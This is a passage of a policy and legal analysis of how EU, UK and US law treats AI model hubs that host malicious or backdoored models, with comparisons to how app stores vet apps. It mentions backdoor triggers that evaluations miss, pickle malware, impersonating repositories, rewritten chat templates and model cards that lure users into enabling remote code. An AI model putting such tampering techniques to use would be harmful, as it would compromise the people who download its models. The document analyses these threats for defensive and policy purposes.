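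*Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025, concerned an advertisement that an unknown person posted on a Romanian marketplace. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and phone number. The marketplace removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the marketplace was partly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and that the hosting exemption did not excuse it from GDPR duties. In effect, such a marketplace has to check advertisements for sensitive personal data before publishing them.

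In Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible To Run A User-Generated...* (2025), Mike Masnick objects that no platform of any size could screen everything users post for data that a court might later consider sensitive. This practical objection is strong, but he goes too far in concluding that no site built on users' posts can operate legally in the EU. The exemption still covers claims unrelated to data protection, which would include most claims about a malicious model. Russmedia matters more for a hub's datasets, which can contain personal details about millions of people. It could also matter where attackers use a hub to store stolen data, as the ARTEX agent was set up to do.

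**Coyote System, 16 June 2026.** Coyote runs a navigation service whose users report roadside checks to one another, and France restricts the sharing of some of those reports. According to the law firm De Bandt, Coyote's algorithm combined the reports, filtered out unconfirmed ones and sent the result to other drivers. The Court held that a company cannot use the exemption if its algorithm determines whether, how and in what order of priority information goes out, because the company then controls that information. The CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), a press release on the judgment, states the rule in terms that could cover almost any ranked feed.

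Matheson reads the judgment more narrowly. The Court cited its earlier ruling that YouTube could recommend videos to suit users' tastes and remain a neutral host, and it distinguished control from mere categorising and indexing. On this reading, a host loses the exemption only if its algorithm goes beyond these functions and determines, in the company's own interest, how content spreads. The Court left it to the French court to decide whether Coyote had lost the exemption.

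**AGCOM v Google Ireland, 16 July 2026.** The Italian communications regulator, AGCOM, fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted online gambling. The CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026) explains that their creators belonged to YouTube's partner programme, which shares advertising revenue with them. Before accepting a partner, Google reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed and newest videos, and its metadata. According to Matheson, the Court found that this review gave Google knowledge of the channel's essential content, which was enough to defeat the exemption.

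A German court has since applied the Coyote test to advertising, holding Meta liable on 17 September 2026 for fake investment advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that used a business's logo and pictures of its founder. Johnson (2026), in *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability*, reports that the judges relied on the control Meta exercised through its algorithms and advertising practices.

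Johnson, of a technology policy institute in Washington, objects that ranking is automatic, so a platform can rank a post without knowing what is in it. This is true, but the Court treats knowledge and control as two separate ways to lose the exemption, so lacking knowledge is not enough to keep it. Johnson is more persuasive about the consequences. A platform that is liable for what it ranks has a reason to rank less, even where ranking helps people find what they need, and the fraudster who placed the advertisement goes unpunished.

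### A hub that ranks, promotes and runs models

Plain storage still looks legally safe. Most programs that load a model request it by name, so the hub's algorithms don't affect which one they get. Every public repository stays available whatever its rank, whereas Coyote's filter determined whether a report reached other drivers at all. Search results and lists that users can sort by date or downloads resemble the indexing that the Court accepts.

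The exemption is less secure for the trending list, because Hugging Face chooses the formula and a top place brings a model to people who were not looking for it. A victim who found the fake OpenAI repository there could argue that Hugging Face had determined its priority, in the Court's sense. The Act's recitals give the company only a partial defence, because they state that recommending content does not by itself give a host specific knowledge of it but do not address control. A court might withdraw the exemption for people who came through the trending list and keep it for those who typed in the repository's name. That would be sensible, since Hugging Face could have kept a two-day-old repository from an unknown account off its front page without inspecting any files.

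Badges and partnerships raise the issue in AGCOM. A hub that confirms only that an account belongs to a certain company learns nothing about the files. Its position would be different if it reviewed a publisher's models and shared revenue with that publisher. Gorwa and Veale's November 2023 comparison of hubs lists no such payments at Hugging Face, but it lists a bounty system at Civitai and a creators' programme at Mage.Space, two sites for image-generation models. The ruling may therefore pose a greater risk to those sites.

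Under AGCOM, a hub that reviews a publisher's most popular models could also lose its exemption for malware that the review missed. Such a review would show what the models are for, but would probably not reveal a hidden payload or a backdoor. The hub would then have to rely on national liability law, where it could argue that it was not at fault because no reasonable check would have found the problem.

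Under these rulings, a hub should not lose the exemption for scanning models for malware, because Article 7 protects voluntary checks of this kind. The Court did not have to apply Article 7 in these cases because the older directive had no equivalent. Lowering a suspicious model in the rankings should also be safe, at least if the hub does it to limit illegal content. But Baneke and colleagues see a tension between the neutrality required for the exemption and the active risk management the Act requires of the largest platforms. Hugging Face would face both requirements if it reached 45 million EU users.

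The exemption may not cover the output of a model that a hub runs on its own machines. It protects the storage of information that a user has provided, which includes uploaded weights but arguably not the text that the hub's computers generate from them for a visitor. If a backdoored model produced harmful instructions through Hugging Face's hosted service, the company would have a weaker defence than if the victim had downloaded the model and run it on their own computer.

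The sale to Nvidia would also complicate the exemption, which covers what users upload but not what the host itself provides. Nvidia publishes its own models on the site, and once it owns the hub, a claimant could argue that these are the host's own content. The two companies might reply that they remain separate legal persons, and the outcome could depend on how closely Nvidia runs the business.

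### Product and cybersecurity law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for products with digital elements, including software, but its recitals largely exclude model hubs. Hosting software on an open repository does not in itself count as placing it on the market. The host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of its own commercial activity. It is also uncertain whether model weights count as software, since the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers that code reads.

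The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that a hub writes itself, such as Hugging Face's transformers library. If the company supplies the library commercially, it counts as the manufacturer and must meet the Act's full requirements. Otherwise it may be an "open-source software steward", the Act's name for an organisation that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators, and report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but it cannot be fined.

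Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The main requirements, including those for stewards, apply from 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must also exercise due diligence over the outside components they use, including open-source ones. That duty gives companies that build products on downloaded models a legal reason to ask where the models came from, even though the hub has no duty to tell them.

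The new Product Liability Directive works in a similar way. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which includes much of what people upload to hubs. But a company that builds a tampered open model into a product and sells it is liable as the product's manufacturer.

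A platform can be liable under the directive only if it lets consumers make contracts with traders and gives the impression that the product comes from the platform itself or from a trader under its control. Even then, it can avoid liability by naming the manufacturer or another responsible firm within a month of a request. A hub would meet these conditions for few of its models. Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A company that lost its cloud credentials to a malicious model could not claim, and in most cases neither could a person who lost money.

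The AI Act leaves the widest gap. Gorwa and Veale noted in 2023 that the draft treated hubs as neither developers nor users of AI. Hubs might have counted as distributors, but that would have conflicted with the liability rules for hosts. They concluded that hubs sat in a kind of regulatory vacuum. The final Act, adopted in 2024, did not close the gap. It keeps the liability exemption for hosts and defines a distributor as someone who makes an AI *system* available, and model weights without an interface are not a system. Hugging Face's Spaces come closer to the definition because they are complete applications, but distributors have duties mainly for high-risk systems.

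Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* reports that the EU finalised amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, in 2026. The amendments postpone most of the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later and do not create a role for hubs. The Act places duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the provider is the company that uploads its model to someone else's repository, not the repository's owner. An anonymous attacker who uploads a poisoned copy is unlikely to comply with these duties. Gorwa and Veale suggest that EU market surveillance law could help, because it lets the authorities that enforce the AI Act order online intermediaries to take products down.

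### The United Kingdom

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 applies to services where users can see what other users upload, and defines content to include data of any description, so a hub with many British users probably falls within it. The Act's strictest duties concern a list of priority offences that includes terrorism, child sexual abuse and fraud but not computer hacking. A model that steals passwords might still be covered, because the fraud offences include supplying tools for fraud. For other crimes against individuals, the service's main duty is to take the content down swiftly once it knows about it, much as in the EU.

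UK criminal law sometimes goes further and treats a tool as if it were the content it can produce. Gorwa and Veale point out that the law on child abuse images covers data that someone could convert into such an image, and conclude that some generative models would undoubtedly qualify. No comparable rule covers a model that could write insecure code when its input contains a trigger. The UK's voluntary code of practice for app stores includes security vetting of submissions, but the government did not write it for model hubs.

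## What United States law requires of a company that hosts models

No federal statute requires a model hub to scan uploads for malware, check who its publishers are or warn people who have downloaded a malicious model. Victims would also struggle to establish such duties by suing, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, blocks most claims against a website over material that its users supplied. A hub usually keeps this protection even if it ignores a file it knows to be illegal, whereas in Europe it can lose its exemption from liability for doing so.

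### Section 230's two shields

The first protection covers hosting. The law, as printed in the US Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* (2017), forbids treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a service keeps this protection even after someone complains about a post. The judges feared that services would otherwise delete whatever anyone objected to. *Section 230*, Holmes's overview for Congress, calls the decision influential.

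Model weights almost certainly count as "information" under Section 230. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), a man sued AOL because another user had sent him a program through a chat room that disrupted his computer. He argued that a program was not "information", but the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, disagreed and applied Section 230. The same reasoning very likely covers a pickle file.

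*Diep v. Apple* resembles a case about an impersonated model. The claimants lost their money after downloading a fake cryptocurrency wallet, with a name much like a real one's, from Apple's App Store. Section 230 barred their main claims, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, upheld the dismissal of their suit.

The second shield protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", or for giving others the technical means to do so. One of Congress's stated aims was to remove disincentives to using filtering technology. A hub therefore doesn't lose the first shield by scanning models, and an uploader will usually have no claim if the hub blocks a harmless model by mistake.

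The Ninth Circuit held in 2019 that this protection does not cover blocking a competitor's software for anticompetitive reasons. Enigma, a maker of security software, had sued its competitor Malwarebytes for flagging Enigma's programs as unwanted. When the case returned in 2023, the court added that calling a competitor's program "malicious" and a "threat" can be a factual claim, and so can be false advertising. These rulings matter more now that Nvidia is buying Hugging Face. If a hub owned by Nvidia wrongly marked another chipmaker's model as unsafe, that chipmaker could cite them as precedent.

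Section 230 also has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law and state laws consistent with it, and Congress added one for sex trafficking in 2018. The criminal exception should rarely matter to a hub, because the federal offence of damaging computers with malicious code requires intent. The intellectual property exception matters for impersonation, since a publisher can sue over the use of its trademark. But in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010) another appeals court held that, to be liable, a marketplace must know about particular infringing listings, not just be generally aware of counterfeits. The person whose passwords the fake model stole cannot use this exception, because the trademark belongs to the publisher.

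### Ranking, converting and running models

Section 230(c)(1) protects a service only for information that someone else provided, so a service loses that protection for anything it helped to create or develop, even "in part". Courts usually ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. Storing a malicious file does not meet that test, but hubs also do other things that might.

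Recommendation is the most disputed of these activities. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after TikTok's feed showed her ten-year-old daughter a video of a "blackout challenge" and the girl died attempting it. The Third Circuit distinguished suing a platform for someone else's expression from suing it for its own, and held that TikTok's recommendation was its own expression. The court relied on a Supreme Court opinion that had described curated feeds as speech protected by the First Amendment.

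Other courts have rejected this reasoning. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) cites 2025 decisions by the Fourth Circuit and a New York appeals court that protected Meta's recommendations. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (2024), by the law professor Eric Goldman, argues that *Anderson* in effect abolishes Section 230 in that circuit. He has a point, because almost every large site ranks what it hosts. But the *Anderson* judges left open the possibility that plain hosting is still protected, suggesting that TikTok would have looked more like a repository if the girl had searched for the video herself.

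Under *Anderson*, as under the recent European rulings, a hub's trending list is harder to defend than plain storage, although the list is the same for everyone, unlike TikTok's personalized feed. The outcome could depend on where the victim sues, because Hugging Face is based in New York, where courts have protected recommendations, but incorporated in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. A clause in its terms of service about where users may sue could therefore affect the outcome as much as how it ranks models.

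Converting a model into another format looks legally safer for a hub. Section 230 expressly includes providers of tools that "reorganize, or translate content", and a faithful conversion adds nothing harmful. If a pickle model has a backdoor in its weights, the safetensors copy will have the same backdoor, which still came from the uploader. The hub would be in a weaker position if a flaw in its converter let an attacker alter the models it converts.

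Whether Section 230 covers a model's output is an open question, according to the Congressional Research Service. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, ties protection to neutral delivery and warns that a platform may lose it if its AI tools transform users' content or generate new material from it. The paper advises companies to separate hosting from generating. Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, told a meeting in February 2026 that it should not protect AI companies over content they generate, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. His opinion does not bind courts, and he presumably had in mind companies that run their own models. A hub running a stranger's backdoored model could argue that the uploader created the harmful behaviour and the hub only supplied the computer. Some judges would probably reject this argument, for the same reason that Europe's hosting exemption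 may not cover such output.

### Claims about design

A claimant can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over the hub's design. In the leading case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two boys who died in a high-speed crash argued that a Snapchat filter showing the user's speed, together with the app's reward system, encouraged dangerous driving. The Ninth Circuit reversed a lower court's dismissal of the claim. *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter* (Goldman, 2021) explains that the judges treated Snap as the maker of a defective product rather than as a publisher.

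The claim has to stand without blaming the company for what its users post. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, stresses this limit in its account of *Lemmon*. This limit would defeat many complaints about hubs. Suppose a hub lets an attacker register a name that a well-known laboratory has given up. That is a design choice, but it hurts nobody until the attacker uploads something, and the hub would argue that the upload caused the harm. A flaw in the hub's own software fits *Lemmon* better, for example if its library ran a repository's code when the user had left trust_remote_code off.

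Design claims have become more common as people sue over chatbots and social media. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit made them more expensive to fight, holding in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal at once when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230, because the law provides a defence to liability, not immunity from being sued. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services of all sizes will have to fight long cases before getting them dismissed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same complaint. Hugging Face could probably afford such a case, particularly under Nvidia, but a volunteer-run hub might have to settle even if it expected to win.

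### What a victim would have to prove

Getting past Section 230 only lets a claim begin. The victim must still show that some other law makes the hub liable.

The most obvious claim against a hub is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. American courts seldom require one party to protect another from a stranger's crime unless the two have a special relationship, such as that of a hotel and its guest. Many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss, the kind most of these attacks cause. The hub's terms of service may also exclude liability.

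Warnings are a partial exception to the general pattern. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman alleged that the owner of a networking site for people in the modeling industry had learned from an outside source that two men were using it to find victims, and had not warned its members. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar her claim, because a warning would not have required the company to remove or change anything users had posted. A hub is in much the same position when a security company reports a malicious model that people have already downloaded. A victim would still have to persuade a state court that the hub owed them a warning.

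Suing a hub for aiding and abetting the attacker is harder. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub argued that social media companies had helped the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and the companies had treated Islamic State's posts like everyone else's. Failing to remove the posts was not enough without some independent duty to act. Under this test, a claim over the pickle model that Hugging Face marked as unsafe but left online would be hard to win, because the company arguably knew about the danger but nothing suggests that it wanted anyone's computer attacked.

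Most American states hold a business that sells a defective product strictly liable for injuries, so the victim need not prove carelessness. A case against Amazon tested whether an online marketplace counts as a seller. Heather Oberdorf lost the sight in one eye when a dog leash she had bought from an outside vendor through Amazon broke, and nobody could find the vendor. A panel of the Third Circuit ruled in 2019 that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. The full court set that decision aside, and the case settled before Pennsylvania's highest court could rule on the question.

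In 2020, a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable to Angela Bolger, who was burned when a replacement laptop battery she had bought from a vendor on its site exploded. Amazon had stored the battery, taken her payment, shipped it in its own packaging and collected a fee. Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because her claim rested on Amazon's part in the sale and not on the vendor's listing. Courts elsewhere have ruled the other way. The Supreme Court of Texas, for example, held in 2021 that Amazon was not a seller of other vendors' goods because it never held title to them.

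Free downloads weaken the comparison. A hub usually charges no fee or commission for a model, so it lacks the revenue that could cover the cost of injuries and the commercial leverage over the supplier that the California court emphasised. But a company that gives out free samples to promote its business can be strictly liable for them, and a hub that sells paid plans might fall into that category. The hub may also be the only party the victim can find, as Amazon was in Oberdorf's case. Even so, strict liability mainly covers physical injury and damage to other property, so someone whose cryptocurrency was stolen through a tampered model would probably recover nothing.

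It is also uncertain whether a model is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that software is not a tangible good, but the court refused to dismiss the claim, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?* (2025), the judge required the alleged defect to lie in the app's design. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its own litigation, according to the National Law Review, and Google argued in May 2026 that chatbot outputs do not suit product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)). All these defendants built and ran their systems. If courts come to treat weights as products, the natural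 defendant is whoever trained or altered them, and a hub would still have to count as a seller to be liable.

### Copyright's notice-and-takedown bargain

Section 230 does not affect copyright law, which has its own safe harbour. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, added in 1998, a host does not pay damages for users' infringing files if it meets certain conditions. It must register an agent to receive complaints, remove material promptly when it receives a valid notice or otherwise learns of the infringement, and have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It must not profit directly from infringement that it could control. It does not have to search for infringing files.

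The uploader can answer with a counter-notice. The host must then restore the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant sues first. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice is liable for the damage it causes.

Hosts receive many bad notices under this system. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. In about 4 per cent of the sample, the targeted material plainly did not match the copyrighted work, which would be roughly 4.5 million requests across the whole set. Nearly 30 per cent raised some question about their validity, though many of those could still have been justified.

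Some false notices are deliberate. In a lawsuit filed in 2023, Google accused a group of using dozens of accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to the group's competitors. The penalty for lying deters few people because the victim must find the sender and prove that the sender knew the claim was false.

Malware reports should be easier to check than copyright complaints. A host cannot tell from a song whether the uploader had permission, but it can open a suspicious model on an isolated machine and see whether it contacts an outside server. People would still have a motive to file false reports, since one could take a competitor's model offline in the week of its release. The rule for restoring files when an uploader fills in a form would also need to change. Restoring a pirated film does limited extra damage, but restoring a password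 stealer would expose more people to it.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court weakened the threat of liability that makes hosts accept this bargain. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers who pirated music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices over two years and cut off 32 subscribers for infringement, and that a jury awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a provider is liable for contributing to users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. Claimants can show intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or offered a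 service tailored to it. Justice Thomas wrote, in a passage quoted in IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Reverses $1 Billion Verdict, Rules Cox Not Contributorily Liable* (2026), that knowing about the infringement and doing too little is not enough.

All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have kept other routes to liability open, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) and Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026). Section 512 is still useful to hosts, because they store copies themselves and so face claims that Cox did not. But a company has less reason to meet a safe harbour's conditions if it would probably win without it. An American safe harbour for malicious models would have the same problem, because hubs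 already have Section 230 and face weak claims even without it. Congress would first have to make hubs liable for something to give them a reason to meet the conditions.

### The 48-hour removal rule

The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, covers sexual images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, sites that mainly provide a forum for users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces the rule. A hub may well count as a covered site and would then have to remove such images from its datasets on request, but model weights that can produce these images are not themselves images.

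The Act's duty to remove identical copies is the most useful part to borrow for malware, because platforms can find them with little computation by comparing cryptographic fingerprints. The 48-hour deadline would have changed little in the cases on record. Hugging Face disabled the ARTEX and Mir2k repositories within about two days of their discovery, and the deadline would have been too slow for the fake OpenAI repository because it topped the trending list in less than a day. The Act also has no counter-notice procedure and no specific penalty for false requests, which makes it easier to abuse than section 512.

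### Advertising a security scan

Section 230 covers information provided by others, so it gives a hub less protection for statements about its own security. The FTC can act against deceptive claims, and state consumer laws often let individuals sue. In 2025 the FTC settled with the web host GoDaddy, which it accused of misleading customers about how well it protected their websites. A hub that described every model as "verified safe" based on a malware scan would be taking a similar risk, since the scan cannot detect a backdoor in the weights.

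Private claimants have had mixed results. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit allowed users to sue over Meta's alleged promise to combat fraudulent advertisements, because a company that makes a promise takes on a duty separate from its role as publisher. In September 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed claims that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe while it offered fraudulent cryptocurrency apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that the judge found the claims barred by Section 230 but let the claimants revise them. A company seems to take on more legal risk when it makes a specific promise than when it gives a general assurance.

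This gives hubs a slightly perverse incentive not to scan, since a hub that scans nothing and promises nothing has no security claim to defend. The remedy is to word security claims accurately. Hugging Face already warns in its documentation that its pickle scan is not foolproof. A label that names the scanner, the date and the kinds of threat it checks for would give users more information than a green tick, and would be harder to call deceptive.

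### Current proposals

A bipartisan bill in Congress would end Section 230 after two years to push technology companies into negotiating a replacement, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Although the bill does not mention hubs, it would change more for them than any other proposal. Repeal would expose hubs to the claims described above, but it would not create a duty to scan or make those claims easier to prove.

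Narrower bills would affect hubs mainly when they run models. Fortune (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz blocked Senator Josh Hawley's No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023, which would have removed protection for generative AI. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers and, in some cases, the businesses that deploy them. A hub that only stores weights fits neither role well. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses with the current Congress.

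On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They warned that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They also found that such models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Backdoors are difficult to find for this reason, but the finding is not evidence that anyone has put one in a Chinese model.

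The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for where models come from, an AI bill of materials (a list of the models and other components inside a product), and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026). None of these would directly bind a hub. The duties would fall on government and on companies that use models, which would then want reliable records of origin from the hub. A country-of-origin rule would also miss most known attacks. The Qwen2 miners were fakes carrying a Chinese model's name, but the danger came from whoever uploaded them, and a poisoned copy of an American model would pass such a rule.

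Other federal efforts also do not cover model hubs. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The government's voluntary safety reviews of new models apparently exclude open weights, though MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that they should include them. Even if they did, a review of the original release would not cover a copy that someone alters and uploads later.

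California has gone further with a law signed in October 2025 that creates a duty specifically for sites offering model weights for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to embed the required marks of origin in the images, video and audio it produces. The duty concerns the origin of a model's output, so a site could comply while hosting a model that steals passwords. It also applies only when the site knows that a system doesn't embed the marks, and a site might argue that Section 230 overrides it.

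## How well app stores keep out malicious apps

Neither European nor American law requires a model hub to check uploads before publishing them. Apple and Google check the apps in their stores, and independent data suggest that apps from the big stores are several times safer than those from most other sources. Malicious apps still get through, and some seem harmless until triggered, much like a backdoored model.

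### From the developer's account to the phone

Developers must register with the store, prove their identity and pay a fee, which is $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google. According to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), the company rejected more than 138,000 developer enrolments in 2025.

The developer then signs the app. An Android phone accepts an update only if the key that signed the old version also signed the new one. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, explain that developers nearly always issue their own certificates, so a signature links two versions to one key holder without showing who that is. Android's source code comes with test keys that anyone can use, and a signature made with one of these doesn't establish even that link. Kotzias and colleagues found apps signed with such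 keys on about 1.8 million of the 12 million phones they studied. Google Play rejects these apps. iPhones run only code signed under a certificate that Apple issued.

Google then runs more than 10,000 automated checks on every app it publishes, and Apple's software compares each app with others and flags suspicious changes in updates. Both companies also use human reviewers. Apple said at a trial in 2021 that it had about 500. If the team is still that size, each reviewer handles about 18,000 submissions a year and has roughly six minutes for each. That is enough time to check whether an app matches its description, but not to find a well-hidden function.

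Google checks apps again after publication. Android phones have a built-in scanner, Play Protect, which covers apps from any source and can warn the user, block an installation or disable an installed app. Google can also delete apps remotely, as it did in March 2011 with dozens of apps that carried the DroidDream malware. Apple can stop apps from opening too. It says that in a single month it prevented 2.9 million attempts to install or launch apps from unapproved sources.

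Users can switch Play Protect off, and attackers know this. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) examined 20 parental-control apps from outside the official store and found that 17 came with instructions to disable it. Play Protect detected 13 of the 20. People also turn it off for their own reasons, such as to run modified games, according to *Virtualization-based Penetration Testing Study for Detecting Accessibility Abuse Vulnerabilities in Banking Apps* (2026). Google now stops users from turning it off during phone calls, because scammers were talking victims through the steps. A hub's warnings have the same weakness, since an attacker can write a model card that instructs readers to set trust_remote_code.

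### What the stores report about themselves

Apple reviewed more than 9.1 million submissions in 2025 and rejected over 2 million, or about 22 per cent. Google publishes the number of apps it blocked but not the number submitted. The earlier Google figures come from Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

| Store and year | Apps or updates blocked before publication | Developer accounts banned |
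|---|---|---|
| Google Play, 2023 | 2.28 million | 333,000 |
| Google Play, 2024 | 2.36 million | 158,000 |
| Google Play, 2025 | 1.75 million | 80,000 |
| Apple's App Store, 2025 | over 2 million | 193,000 |

Most of these rejections were probably unrelated to malware. Apple lists 443,000 for privacy violations, 371,000 for copying, spam or misleading users, and 22,000 for hidden features. More than half are unexplained, and Apple gives no separate figure for malware.

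Apple also removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and were then changed to defraud people. This tactic seems to be common in app stores, and it resembles what Mir2k's operator did by rewriting chat templates after upload.

Mobile Marketing Reads takes Google's falling numbers as a sign that fewer malicious apps reach the store. That may be right, but the numbers would also fall if attackers got better at passing the checks. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how many malicious apps the store let in, which neither company publishes. IBTimes UK points out that neither company has outside auditors check its figures.

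### What independent researchers measured

Kotzias and colleagues avoided this problem by studying phones instead of stores. They used a security company's logs of the apps installed on 12 million Android devices between June and September 2019, and of the program that installed each app. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it.

| Where the app came from | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of app files that were unwanted |
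|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Restored from a backup or an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Downloaded through a browser | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

An app file from another store was thus about five times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play. Review may not explain the whole gap, because people who install apps from elsewhere may also want riskier apps. But the rate varied widely among the other stores. It was 0.7 per cent at Amazon's and 11.7 per cent at Huawei's, which suggests that how a store is run matters a good deal. Google Play still delivered two-thirds of all unwanted installs because nearly everyone uses it.

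The 0.6 per cent figure for apps is not fairly comparable with the highest rate in the Hugging Face surveys, 0.039 per cent. About 60 per cent of the unwanted app files were nuisances such as aggressive advertising, which has no real equivalent among models, and antivirus companies have had far longer to learn to recognise bad apps than bad models.

Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, measured how long harmful apps last in app stores. Using similar logs from 2019 and early 2020, they measured the time between the first and last times any phone installed a given app from a given store. The average was 77 days for Google Play and 34 days for other stores. The smaller stores may not remove harmful apps any faster, because an app with few users is rarely installed, which shortens its measured life.

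Shen and colleagues also found that harmful apps sometimes persist after removal. They traced 3,553 that appeared in another store and about 14,000 that Samsung's phone-transfer tool had copied to new phones. Android security apps can warn users about a harmful app but cannot delete it, and users kept such apps for about three weeks on average after the first warning. Two of the three researchers worked for Norton, which sells security apps and would benefit if those apps could delete others, but the delay is a simple measurement. A model hub that can only warn users should expect many of them to do nothing.

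### Failures in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 an app called MySupport appeared on Apple's App Store, presented as a tool for customers of Italian phone companies to test call quality and network speed. It contained spyware that the Italian digital rights group Osservatorio Nessuno later named UltraMob. According to *UltraMob, spyware listed on the App Store for about six months* (2026), the app got access to the microphone through an "audio test" that asked the user to repeat some numbers, and to the photo library through a tool for deleting duplicates. The spyware started only after the user entered a redemption code and ran a shortcut. The researchers found no victims, and Apple removed the app on 7 October after they reported it.

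A reviewer without the redemption code, which worked like a backdoor's trigger, would have seen a harmless utility. Apple's problem was still easier than a model hosting platform's, because an app's hidden function is written in program code that an expert can analyze, while model weights contain nothing comparable to read.

Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found four malicious apps in Microsoft's store, three posing as tools for two-factor login codes and one as an AI image enhancer. The apps were downloaded a few hundred times between September and November. They installed programs that let an attacker run commands on the computer, and some asked for permission to exempt the whole main drive from virus scans, according to CyberSec24's *Fake Authenticator Apps Planted Backdoors on Windows PCs* (2026). All four had signed installers. 凤凰网's *披着双重身份验证器、AI图像编辑器的外皮，多款恶意应用一度现身微软商店* (2026) reports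 that three of the apps appeared only after Microsoft had removed the first, and that these three had the features they advertised. The operator of the Qwen2 miners on Hugging Face also came back within days of a takedown.

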